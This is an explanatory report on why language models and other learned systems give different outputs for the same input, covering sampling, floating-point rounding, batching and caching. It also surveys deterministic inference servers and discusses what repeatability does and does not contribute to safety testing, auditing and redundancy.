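# Can a non-deterministic learned system be trusted when it may give different outputs for the same input?

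## Why does a learned system give different outputs for the same input?

A learned system is software that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Most learned systems today are neural networks, and the best known are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them are non-deterministic, which means that the same request, under the same stated settings, can produce different outputs on different runs.

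In a chat, the outputs often differ only in wording. The differences matter more when a language model runs as an agent, in a loop where other software turns its output into actions (a database query, a refund, a change to some code) and feeds the results back in. *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message from the same customer and may check the account in one run but pass the case to a human in another.

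In this report, a solution is the output, plan or sequence of actions that a system produces in one run. An outcome is the real-world result that the requirement is about, such as two aircraft staying safely apart. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Two runs can produce different solutions but the same outcome, so variation alone doesn't determine whether a system is safe. The source of the variation does matter, because some of it is deliberate, some is an unintended result of how servers do arithmetic, and some comes from outside the model.

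### From scores to words

A trained neural network is a mathematical function with many numerical parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Running the network means doing a long series of multiplications and additions with them. Some training methods add randomness, for instance by switching off parts of the network at random, but standard software disables this after training.

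A language model applies such a function to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The network takes all the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as a candidate for the next place. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

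Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a lower one makes them more lopsided. Hydari and Iqbal apply this formula to a toy vocabulary of four possible next steps for the support agent, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
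|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The software then has to pick a token, and in sampling it does so at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, the toy agent would look up the order in about 64 runs out of 100, escalate in about 20, and flatly deny the request in about 2, even though the scores are the same in every run.

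To draw a token, the software divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then takes a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so in principle, sampling with the same probabilities and the same seed produces the same text.

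Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling one. It is also called temperature zero, which software handles as a special case because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. With either method, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

Deliberate sampling is the most obvious cause of variation, but answers still vary when an operator switches it off. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that even at a temperature of 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic".

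### Three things that are not non-determinism

Before going into why, it is worth setting aside some other complaints that people tend to file under the same heading.

Sensitivity means that a small change to the input produces a large change in the output. A reworded question is a different input, so even a deterministic program may respond to it quite differently. Sensitivity is harder to distinguish from the effects of rounding error when the change is very small. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, altered the numbers that represent a prompt inside two language models, by amounts far too small to correspond to any change in wording. Below a certain threshold, the output stayed exactly constant. Somewhat above it, rounding errors dominated and the output varied erratically. With larger alterations, the effect of the change itself outweighed the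 rounding errors, and only this case is sensitivity in the ordinary sense.

Non-determinism is also different from error. A system can give the same wrong answer every time, or ten differently worded answers that are all correct. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, formally defined deterministic operation for language-model servers and noted that a server may meet the definition while computing something other than what the model's design prescribes.

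Outputs can also differ because the model itself has changed. If a provider replaces the model in June, the May and July answers come from different functions. Cohere, another company that sells access to language models, offers a seed setting for reproducible results but warns that behind-the-scenes updates to the model may invalidate it.

Non-determinism, sensitivity to wording, error and model changes require different tests. Running the same input a hundred times in an afternoon measures non-determinism. Rewording the input measures sensitivity, and marking the answers against a key measures error. A model change shows up only if somebody repeats the tests later. A vendor who reports only one of these results hasn't said much about the others.

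### Sums that depend on their order

The root cause of variation in greedy decoding is how computers store numbers. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent, and the computer rounds after every addition. This rounding means that (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c), even though the two are equal in ordinary arithmetic.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 to show that the order of addition can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the numbers that can be represented between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding 0.0016 moves the sum by less than half the gap, so it rounds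 back to 1. The same happens when 0.0027 is added, so the total is 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with many more digits, the two orders agree for this sum, though not for every sum.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more drastic example. He took eight numbers whose true total is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

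All of those totals are extremely close to zero, and the differences in their last digits don't matter for most purposes. But greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token at every step, so when two tokens are nearly tied, those digits can determine which one it picks.

This shows that the order of addition matters, but not why the order would change between runs.

### Why "GPUs are random" is a poor explanation

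Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. According to a popular account, these calculations finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive, so the rounding differs from run to run.

He tested this by multiplying the same two large matrices on a GPU a thousand times. The result was identical to the last bit every time, even though the calculation involved plenty of parallel work and rounding. Some operations do add numbers in whatever order they arrive. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier et al., 2024) describes a small neural network in which one such operation was the only source of run-to-run variation. So the popular account is true of some programs, but the forward pass of a typical language model, the calculation that leads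 from the text to the scores, contains no such operations.

The same request can be processed in batches of different sizes. A server groups many users' requests into a batch because that uses the chip far more efficiently, and the size of the batch varies with the load. The routines that do the arithmetic adapt to that size. A large batch gives each part of the chip whole sums to compute, but a small one would leave many parts idle, so the routine splits a single sum among several parts and adds up the partial totals at the end. The split changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on a different way of getting repeatable output, traces the variation to the same source.

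The server would give the same results if the same set of requests arrived in the same way. But a single user neither knows nor controls what everyone else is sending, so the answers seem to vary for no reason. The server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Chips other than GPUs have this problem too.

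In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) tested the effects of repetition and batching separately. They ran the same sequences through a small language model one at a time, twice, and then in batches of 32, checking which token had the highest score at each of 32,640 steps. Repeating the one-at-a-time run changed none of these tokens, while batching changed 62 (0.19%). In all 62 cases, the two highest scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of steps overall.

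Batches of 16, 32 and 64 also disturbed the scores in exactly the same way, down to the number of changed tokens. Random noise wouldn't do that, so the software is probably switching among a few fixed ways of doing the sum. In one version of the model, the batch effect appeared in over half of all steps when the input was 256 tokens long and disappeared completely at 512, so someone who tested only at 512 would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic. The 0.19% figure comes from a model that is tiny by current standards and probably shouldn't be applied to others; the paper cites earlier work on larger models that found 0.3 to 1.3%.

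Rounding differences also affect sampling. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined token probabilities in four models while varying the other prompts processed at the same time. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. These shifts slightly move the boundaries on the line used in the lookup described above. A fixed seed still supplies the same number, but that number occasionally lands on a different token.

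### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

He's team measured this effect on a real server by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large, openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They set the temperature to zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with the physicist's date of birth and the word "in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team switched to batch-invariant routines, which were slower, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

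Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are correct. Counting distinct texts would make this system look quite unreliable, even though the birthplace is right in each one. The experiment measured only the texts, so it doesn't show whether any of the 80 got a later fact wrong.

### How a rounding difference grows

A rounding difference in the last digit can lead to a different answer because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Once one run has produced "Queens, New York" and another "New York City", the model is continuing two different texts, so the answers can keep diverging without any further rounding differences.

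Longer answers are more likely to contain a flipped token. Suppose, for illustration, that each token had a 0.19% chance of flipping and that these chances were independent (they aren't, because near-ties are more common in some passages than in others). The chance of at least one flip in n tokens would then be 1 − 0.9981^n, which is about 17% for 100 tokens and about 85% for 1,000.

Tiny disturbances can also grow earlier, inside the calculation for a single token. A network computes in successive layers, each of which takes the previous layer's results as its input. Islam and colleagues found that in the early layers, a tiny disturbance tends either to die out completely or to grow quickly. Most of the disturbances they introduced had no effect by the end of the calculation, but a few produced sudden jumps.

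In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test results. They ran four language models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before answering. Each model tackled each set under 12 hardware arrangements, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The main tests used greedy decoding, and the team repeated them in three number formats.

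The largest effect was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. In bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 arrangements. The length of its answers had a standard deviation of 9,189 tokens for an average problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. In FP32, both standard deviations were zero. The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract is the standard deviation, not the gap between the best and worst results. With 12 values, that gap must be at least 17 points.

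That number comes from a small test, where each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a much bigger set, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in bfloat16, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point between arrangements, against 2.2% in FP32. Individual problems may still have switched between right and wrong, since a stable average can hide many such changes.

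The reasoning models varied more than the other two. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on AIME'24 and 211 tokens in length, though the study also limited such models to 2,048 tokens, which leaves less room to vary. Long answers explain part of the difference. The other part seems to be that reasoning text has many points where two next words are almost equally likely. In one example from the study, two runs matched until the next word could be "know" or "have". One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The choice hardly seems to matter mathematically, but it changed the rest of the working.

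*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) also supports this explanation. It reports that, after a switch in number format, reasoning models gave exactly the same text 10 to 15 percentage points less often than ordinary models of the same size. Because the experiments compared formats rather than repeated runs, they don't show how often repeated runs differ.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel work on the chip, and He quotes their passage as an example of the "GPUs are random" account. He is probably right about the mechanism, but Yuan's measurements don't depend on which explanation is correct, because the team deliberately changed the hardware and batch size and recorded what happened.

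### What the server remembers

Servers use other shortcuts besides batching to run faster. An agent sends its entire conversation to the model again at every step. To avoid reprocessing all of it, servers save and reuse the intermediate results for the beginning of the prompt, which is called prefix caching. They also split long prompts into chunks and process these one after another. Either shortcut changes how many tokens go through the network in one pass, which can change the order of addition, just as the batch size does.

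Qin and colleagues tested each shortcut separately on vLLM, a widely used server program, in its default mode. They compared the complete list of scores for the next token and counted a match only when every bit agreed. With Llama 3.1 8B, 177 of 296 comparisons matched when the batch changed, 49 of 90 when the chunks changed, and 3 of 14 when a cached prefix was reused. With Gemma 3 4B, none of the 90 chunk comparisons matched. The test is very strict, and most of the mismatches would not have changed the chosen token. Still, the results show that chunking and prefix reuse need to be controlled as well as batch size.

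For agents, prefix caching can be a large source of variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) first removed the other causes by using greedy decoding, a fixed seed and one request at a time. With prefix caching off, every token and every probability matched in 800 pairs of repeated agent episodes, spread over ten combinations of model, number format and server program. Turning the cache on made between 36% and 91% of episodes take a different course from the uncached version, depending on the combination. These percentages don't measure whether the agents still completed their tasks. The first difference usually came within the first few of roughly ten requests, and the rest of the episode built on it.

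Another control in the same paper reset the cache to a known state before each run. The cached and uncached versions then each repeated their own output exactly, but the two outputs still differed. The server therefore did the same thing every time when given the same request and the same cache contents from earlier requests. The user supplies only the request, and the default settings don't reset the cache.

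### Everything around the model

Other causes lie outside the model. The user's text is usually a small part of what the model receives. The surrounding software adds hidden instructions, notes from earlier conversations, documents from a search and a list of available tools, and any of these may differ between two runs that look identical to the user. An agent that queries a live database at nine o'clock and again at ten may get different results. A slow website can cause a timeout, and the agent then takes a fallback route that it didn't take on the previous run.

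Hydari and Iqbal stress that a seed does not help here, since it cannot keep a webpage from changing. To repeat such a run, an engineer has to record the full context and the tools' replies and play them back. Silent model updates are, in practice, another cause. Strictly speaking, an update is a change in the system over time, but a user who gets a new answer to the same request cannot tell an update from run-to-run variation unless the provider discloses the version.

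All these layers affect one another. In the tutorial's support example, a few different tokens turn a call to the order-lookup tool into a call to the escalation tool. The escalation tool returns a different result, which changes the model's next input, and a customer ends up waiting for a human. Or an agent might write a database query that selects active accounts in one run and both active and pending accounts in the next, a minor change in the text that changes which people the query returns.

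### Learned, and completely repeatable

These causes (sampling, shared servers, caches and tools) all come from how people run the system. Learning does not itself make a system non-deterministic, and a simple enough deployment can give the same output for the same input every time.

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) trained a small neural network to sort pictures into ten categories and ran it on four Raspberry Pi computers that had three different processor designs among them. The network processed one picture at a time, with no sampling and no other users. Under the standard software option, the outputs for all 1,000 test pictures were identical to the last bit on all four machines. The network's accuracy was only 63.4%, and rerunning it would not have corrected its errors.

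Then they changed only the software component that carries out the arithmetic on one machine. All 1,000 outputs changed slightly, but every predicted category stayed the same. The two versions are equivalent if people use only the category. A later program that used the exact confidence figures, for example to raise an alarm above some threshold, would be affected by the difference.

The same input can give different outputs even on fixed hardware. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, ran fixed image networks on fixed inputs across 75 platforms. The results differed between platforms and sometimes between runs on the same platform. On GPUs, a main cause was that the software selects its algorithm at run time. Such differences usually don't change the label, but one picture was almost exactly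 on the boundary between two categories. Two Intel processors labelled it a shirt and an AMD processor labelled it a coat, with confidence figures less than a millionth apart.

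## Can the variation be removed, and would that make the system safe?

An operator can switch off deliberate sampling with one setting. Variation that comes from the server's arithmetic takes much more work to remove, but several teams have done it since September 2025, and the overhead has fallen considerably. Their systems give repeatable outputs on one fixed set of hardware and software, but repeatability alone mostly doesn't make a system safer.

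### Fixing the order of addition

The standard remedy is to replace the server's routines with batch-invariant ones. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a sum of four numbers. An ordinary routine computes it as (a + b) + (c + d) in a small batch and as ((a + b) + c) + d in a larger one. The batch-invariant routine uses the first grouping in both cases, even though splitting the sum adds unnecessary work in the larger batch.

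Thinking Machines had to do this for the three operations in a language model that add up long lists. For matrix multiplication, the team used one configuration for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than the standard library. Attention, which combines information from earlier tokens, was harder because the list grows with the text. The usual routine sets the number of pieces and divides the list evenly, so 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250. The team instead fixed the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the same list becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and the boundaries fall in the same places no matter how many tokens the server is processing.

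These routines made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with its default settings, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after the team improved the attention routine.

The slowdown also affects requests that don't need repeatable output. *LLM-42* gives an example from SGLang, another widely used server program. With eleven ordinary requests running, the server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the rate fell to 415.

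### Checking, padding and pinning

Rounding rarely changes a token, so most of a fast server's output already matches what a repeatable server would have produced. The LLM-42 system therefore generates output quickly and checks it afterwards.

The server first processes the prompt in a repeatable way, which yields a reliable first token. It then generates a few more tokens, say three, in an ordinary mixed batch. It runs all four through the same model again in a block of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If this second pass reproduces the three candidates, the server releases them, along with one further token that the pass computed. If the second candidate differs, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the checked version, throws away the third and continues from there. It also overwrites the saved intermediate results with those from the checking pass,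 because small errors in the originals could change a later token. Every checking pass produces at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

Users can request this for individual prompts. In the eleven-request example, the server then produced 911 tokens per second. The main drawback is discarded work, and the amount depends on the block size. In one test, recomputation was 6.81% with 32-token blocks and 46.41% with 256-token blocks. The amount also seems to depend on the model. With 64-token blocks, Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 rejected 18% of the quickly generated tokens from Qwen3-8B, but 45% from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. They suspect that a rounding difference can send a token to a different part, so that the two runs then do different calculations.

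Their own system, CoRun, prevents the differences. Most fast routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each new prompt alone and then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy entries. It also ties the random-number sequence to the request instead of its place in the batch, so sampling with a fixed seed is repeatable too. On three large models, its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Padding makes sense mainly on a busy server. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once it padded to more than 64 places.

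Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, apply a similar idea to selected requests while letting them share a batch with others. They also found that on an H100, a common data-centre GPU, the default attention routine gave different answers to the same prompt even when the server processed that prompt alone. Switching to another routine removed the variation. They didn't establish the mechanism, but the result suggests that engineers should test their own combination of chip and software before attributing all the variation to batching.

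The method with the smallest slowdown so far is *Detent*, published in November 2026. Xin, Feng and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are individually batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the server chooses a routine based on the batch. Detent tunes the few values that determine this choice for the expected traffic beforehand, then keeps them fixed. In tests on two models, each output token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. But in the worst case, settings tuned for one kind of traffic took 4.17 times as long on another kind as the right settings did.

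### What exactly does the server promise?

Identical answers in a test don't tell a user which changes of circumstance the server can cope with. Qin and colleagues therefore wrote a formal definition. Let W be the configuration, meaning the model's weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that affects the result. For each token that a request r receives during a run T, record the pair (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the exact bits of the model's scores and y is the token. Let view(r, T) be the list of these pairs in order. The server is deterministic if, for any two runs T₁ and T₂ under the same W and any two newly admitted requests r₁ and r₂:

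prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂) and sampler₀(r₁) = sampler₀(r₂)
⇒ view(r₁, T₁) ⪯ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ⪯ view(r₁, T₁)

Here sampler₀ is the sampler's starting state, including the seed, and ⪯ means "is identical to the beginning of". The same prompt and seed must give scores and tokens that are identical to the last bit at every position that both runs reach. Sampling is allowed because the seed counts as part of the input. Batches, chunks and caches are not in the definition, so none of them may change the scores or tokens.

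In September 2026, the team tested the two servers' deterministic modes against this definition, each with two attention routines, called FA3 and Triton. Every configuration faced 784 comparisons per model. With Llama 3.1 8B, both versions of vLLM's mode and the FA3 version of SGLang's matched every time. The Triton version of SGLang's mode matched whenever the batch or chunks changed. It matched in only 3 of 384 cases, however, when the comparison was between generating a text token by token and reading the same text in one go. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed in every category:

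| Gemma 3 4B: matching pairs | Batch changed (of 296) | Chunks changed (of 90) | Generated or read (of 384) | Cached prefix reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

This is less serious than it looks, because the test is so strict, and Qin's team doesn't regard every mismatch as a bug. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature and lists the models on which its developers have tested it, which include Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. Somebody who switches on a "deterministic mode" without reading the list could easily assume it has been tested on their model when it hasn't.

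Vosti, in the last row, is the team's own server. It chooses its routines once, at startup, regardless of load, and reuses a cached result only when all the preceding tokens are identical. A computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and caching cannot change a request's output, and a second program checks that the GPU routines perform the same operations in the same order. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, compared with about 14,000 for the server, and holds only if the compiler and the GPU behave as expected. Across seven models, Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It generated tokens at 1.36 to 3.19 times the rate of vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both servers' default settings. It runs on only one GPU.

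All these guarantees hold only within W. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) examines pairs of implementations that are each perfectly repeatable but disagree with each other. Less work has been done on other kinds of model. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of text-to-image systems, found no earlier work evaluating an equivalent fix for them.

### Repeating an answer doesn't correct it

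In tests by Xin and colleagues, making two models' outputs repeatable did not make them more accurate. The models answered 1,319 school mathematics problems while the server was lightly loaded, busier and overloaded. With SGLang's standard settings, the load changed the final answer on 33 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and on 16 for Llama-3.1-70B. In SGLang's deterministic mode, even the wording stayed the same. Qwen's accuracy was 93.7% to 94.0% with the standard settings and 93.6% in the deterministic mode. Llama's was 94.6% to 94.9% with the standard settings and 94.7% in the deterministic mode. About one answer in seventeen was wrong in either mode, and the deterministic mode gave the same wrong answers each time.

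That is what one should expect, and for sampling with a fixed seed it is easy to prove. Let L(x, s) be 1 if input x with seed s gives an unsafe output, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that inputs arrive at random from some population of real requests. If the system draws a new seed for each one, its failure rate is the average over both inputs and seeds:

R = Eₓ Eₛ[L(x, s)]

If the operator fixes one seed s for good, the failure rate on fresh inputs becomes R(s) = Eₓ[L(x, s)]. This may be higher or lower than R. But averaged over the seeds that the operator might have chosen, it is

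Eₛ[R(s)] = Eₛ Eₓ[L(x, s)] = Eₓ Eₛ[L(x, s)] = R

The middle step only swaps the order of averaging, which is valid as long as the choice of seed doesn't depend on the inputs. So an operator who sets the seed to 42 out of habit has no reason to expect fewer unsafe outputs.

Fixing the seed does change how the failures cluster. Suppose 100 different requests each give an unsafe output with 5% of seeds, and each request arrives 20 times. On average, 100 of the 2,000 outputs will be unsafe, whether the seed is fixed or fresh each time. With fresh seeds, the unsafe outputs are spread across about 64 of the 100 requests. With a fixed seed, they all come from about five requests, which give an unsafe output all 20 times, so asking again doesn't help.

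If an operator tests many seeds and keeps the best one, that seed's score may be due to luck. Suppose the operator tries 1,000 seeds on 100 test inputs, each input fails with 5% of seeds, and a seed's success on one input is independent of its success on the others. A given seed has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of passing all 100, or about 0.6%, so about six seeds will have a perfect record. Each of them would still fail on about 5% of new inputs. Selection would work only if some seeds were better on inputs in general, and there is no obvious reason why a starting value for a random-number generator should have that property.

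A safety test with one fixed seed has the same weakness, since it is a single draw. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports 70,080 responses to harmful requests from four fairly small models, across several seeds and temperatures. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal in some runs but not in others. At temperature 1, a single run agreed with the verdict from many runs 90.3% of the time. A tester who fixed the seed might be reassured by getting the same results every time, but about one verdict in ten would be wrong.

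### Greedy decoding is a different case

The proof doesn't cover greedy decoding, because greedy decoding changes the probabilities. Suppose a model makes a single choice between a safe option and an unsafe one, and gives the unsafe option probability p. Sampling fails with probability p. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, so it never fails if p is below 50% and always fails if p is above 50%.

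Greedy decoding helps if the model's most likely output is usually right and hurts if it is usually wrong. If p is 40% in nine cases out of ten and 60% in the tenth, sampling fails 42% of the time and greedy decoding only 10%. If the proportions are reversed, sampling fails 58% of the time and greedy decoding 90%.

With longer outputs, greedy decoding can produce an unsafe result even when the model puts most of its probability on safe ones, because it picks the most likely next step, which may not lead to the most likely complete answer. Suppose an agent's first step is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. After A, the next step is unsafe with probability 55%, and after B it is always safe. Sampling takes the unsafe step in 33% of runs (0.6 × 0.55). Greedy decoding picks A and then the unsafe step every time.

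Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a greedy test run shows only one output for each prompt, so it can't reveal harmful outputs that the model would produce only occasionally. This matters a lot if the deployed system samples. If it is greedy too, and really is deterministic, those outputs won't appear for that exact prompt, but a slightly different wording may produce them. Joshi and colleagues also argue that determinism is the wrong goal for language models altogether. This seems too strong, and they themselves accept that determinism is useful for debugging, regression testing and some audits.

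### What repeatability is good for

Removing the variation mostly helps people who have to find out why something happened. If an agent issues a wrong refund once in 500 runs, an engineer may spend days trying to reproduce it. On a repeatable system, the engineer can reproduce the fault at once, then remove one document or instruction at a time to see which one matters. Repeatability also helps with regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken anything. If the old version always gives the same output, any change after the update comes from the update. Otherwise, the engineer has to run each version many times and decide whether the difference is more than chance.

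Repeatable outputs would also help accident investigators and auditors. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same deployment and settings can re-run a request and check the output bit for bit, so a company could not easily misreport what its model had produced. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) argues that re-running a model isn't a dependable way to audit what it did earlier, and that an audit needs a record made at the time. Repeatable servers weaken the first claim but not the second, because replaying an agent's run still requires saved inputs and tool replies.

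Repeatable arithmetic can also help during training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates practice answers and then learns from their scores, but the software for the two stages often computes slightly different probabilities for the same text. Xin and colleagues trained a small model with a recipe that other researchers had already found to be unstable. With standard software, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When the probabilities from the two stages matched to the last bit, training stayed stable. Repeatable arithmetic produced a better model in this case, but the improvement had nothing to do with giving users the same answer each time.

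### What it can cost

Removing the variation slows the system down, though the slowdown is shrinking. A more serious problem is that identical copies of a deterministic system fail on the same inputs. On 28 August 2023, NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK, received a flight plan containing two different waypoints with the same name. The program that processes flight plans couldn't handle it and went into a fail-safe mode. Control passed to the backup, which had separate hardware, power and data feeds, according to The Stack's *legacy airlines exposing the tech meltdown behind bank holiday flight chaos*. The backup followed the same logic, so it shut down too, and staff had to process flight plans by hand.

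This was conventional software, not a neural network, and NATS reported that safety was maintained throughout. The separate hardware would have protected against a broken machine or a power cut, but not against an input that made the program fail. Random variation probably wouldn't have helped much either, since both copies would still have had the same faulty rule. A backup that worked in a different way would have had a better chance. But for a learned system whose errors do vary with the seed, fixing the same seed in every copy removes what little independence the copies had. It also means that disagreement between runs can no longer reveal an uncertain answer. And anyone who finds an input that produces a harmful output can expect it to work again.

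### The case for demanding it anyway

The best argument for repeatability concerns accountability. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which promotes a rival kind of model, argues strongly that for decisions such as an insurer's reserve estimate or an allocation of capital, the answer must be correct, it must be the same tomorrow, and an independent party must be able to reconstruct it from the same inputs. A customer refused a loan can fairly object if an identical application would have succeeded an hour earlier because the server was less busy. The variation can affect more than wording. Qi and colleagues ran 188 requests that required a model to call a software function, and in two of them the call changed when only the shape of the batch did.

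Repeatability can also make testing conclusive when the possible inputs are few enough to list. If a deterministic controller can receive only 5,000 inputs, 5,000 test runs cover them all, and every input that passes will keep passing until somebody changes the system. A varying controller that passes once on each input might still fail on the second try. The possible inputs can't all be listed when they are free text or camera images, so for most language-model agents this advantage covers only the cases somebody has tested.

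Repeatable runs now add between 4% and 17% overhead in good conditions, so speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid them in a high-stakes system. Runs can also be both repeatable and varied. Servers such as CoRun and Vosti treat the seed as part of the input, so an operator can draw a new seed for each request, save it with the prompt and the tool replies, and replay the run exactly if something goes wrong. Different copies then keep whatever independence sampling gives them. This doesn't help the loan applicant, whose second application would get a new seed and could get a different answer. Where equal treatment is required, either the seed has to stay fixed or the final decision has to come from a rule that gives the same result whatever the model writes.

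## When are different solutions equally acceptable?

Some requirements have only one correct output, while others can be met by many different outputs. A program that multiplies 17 by 23 has to return 391, but a program that plans a drive from London to Leeds in under five hours can return any of many routes. If it returns a different one of these routes tomorrow, it still meets the requirement.

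To make this precise, let x be an input and y a possible output. A requirement R(x, y) is a condition that is either true or false for each pair. The acceptable set for x contains every output that makes it true:

A(x) = { y : R(x, y) is true }

The multiplication has one acceptable answer, while the drive usually has many acceptable routes. If congestion makes every route take at least five hours, the set of acceptable routes is empty, and the system needs some other response, such as reporting that it has failed.

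For learned systems, R usually covers only part of what people want. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to translate English into Hindi correctly, so engineers specify particular properties instead. Each property has a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the output. For example, a neural network that steers an aircraft away from others should turn it right if another aircraft approaches from the left. The network can choose an ordinary right turn or a strong one, and either satisfies this property.

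### Programs that may return either answer

For half a century, computer scientists have worked with requirements that allow more than one answer. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) described a program that finds the position of the largest number in a list. In the list 3, 7, 7, 2, the largest number is in both the second and third positions. The specification allows the program to return either position.

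Dijkstra also gave a way to prove such programs correct. For a program S and a condition R on its result, he defined the weakest precondition, wp(S, R), as the condition on the starting state under which S is guaranteed to finish with R true. Where the program can choose among several branches, at least one must be available and every available branch must lead to R; it isn't enough for one of them to do so.

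The guarantee covers only the condition. The program above is guaranteed to return either "second" or "third", but not one of them in particular. If a colleague sees "second" in every test and writes another program that relies on that result, the new program may fail one day even though the first one still meets its specification.

Dijkstra admitted that he had resisted the idea of non-deterministic programs. On the hardware he was used to, a program that gave different results on different runs was a strong sign of a broken machine.

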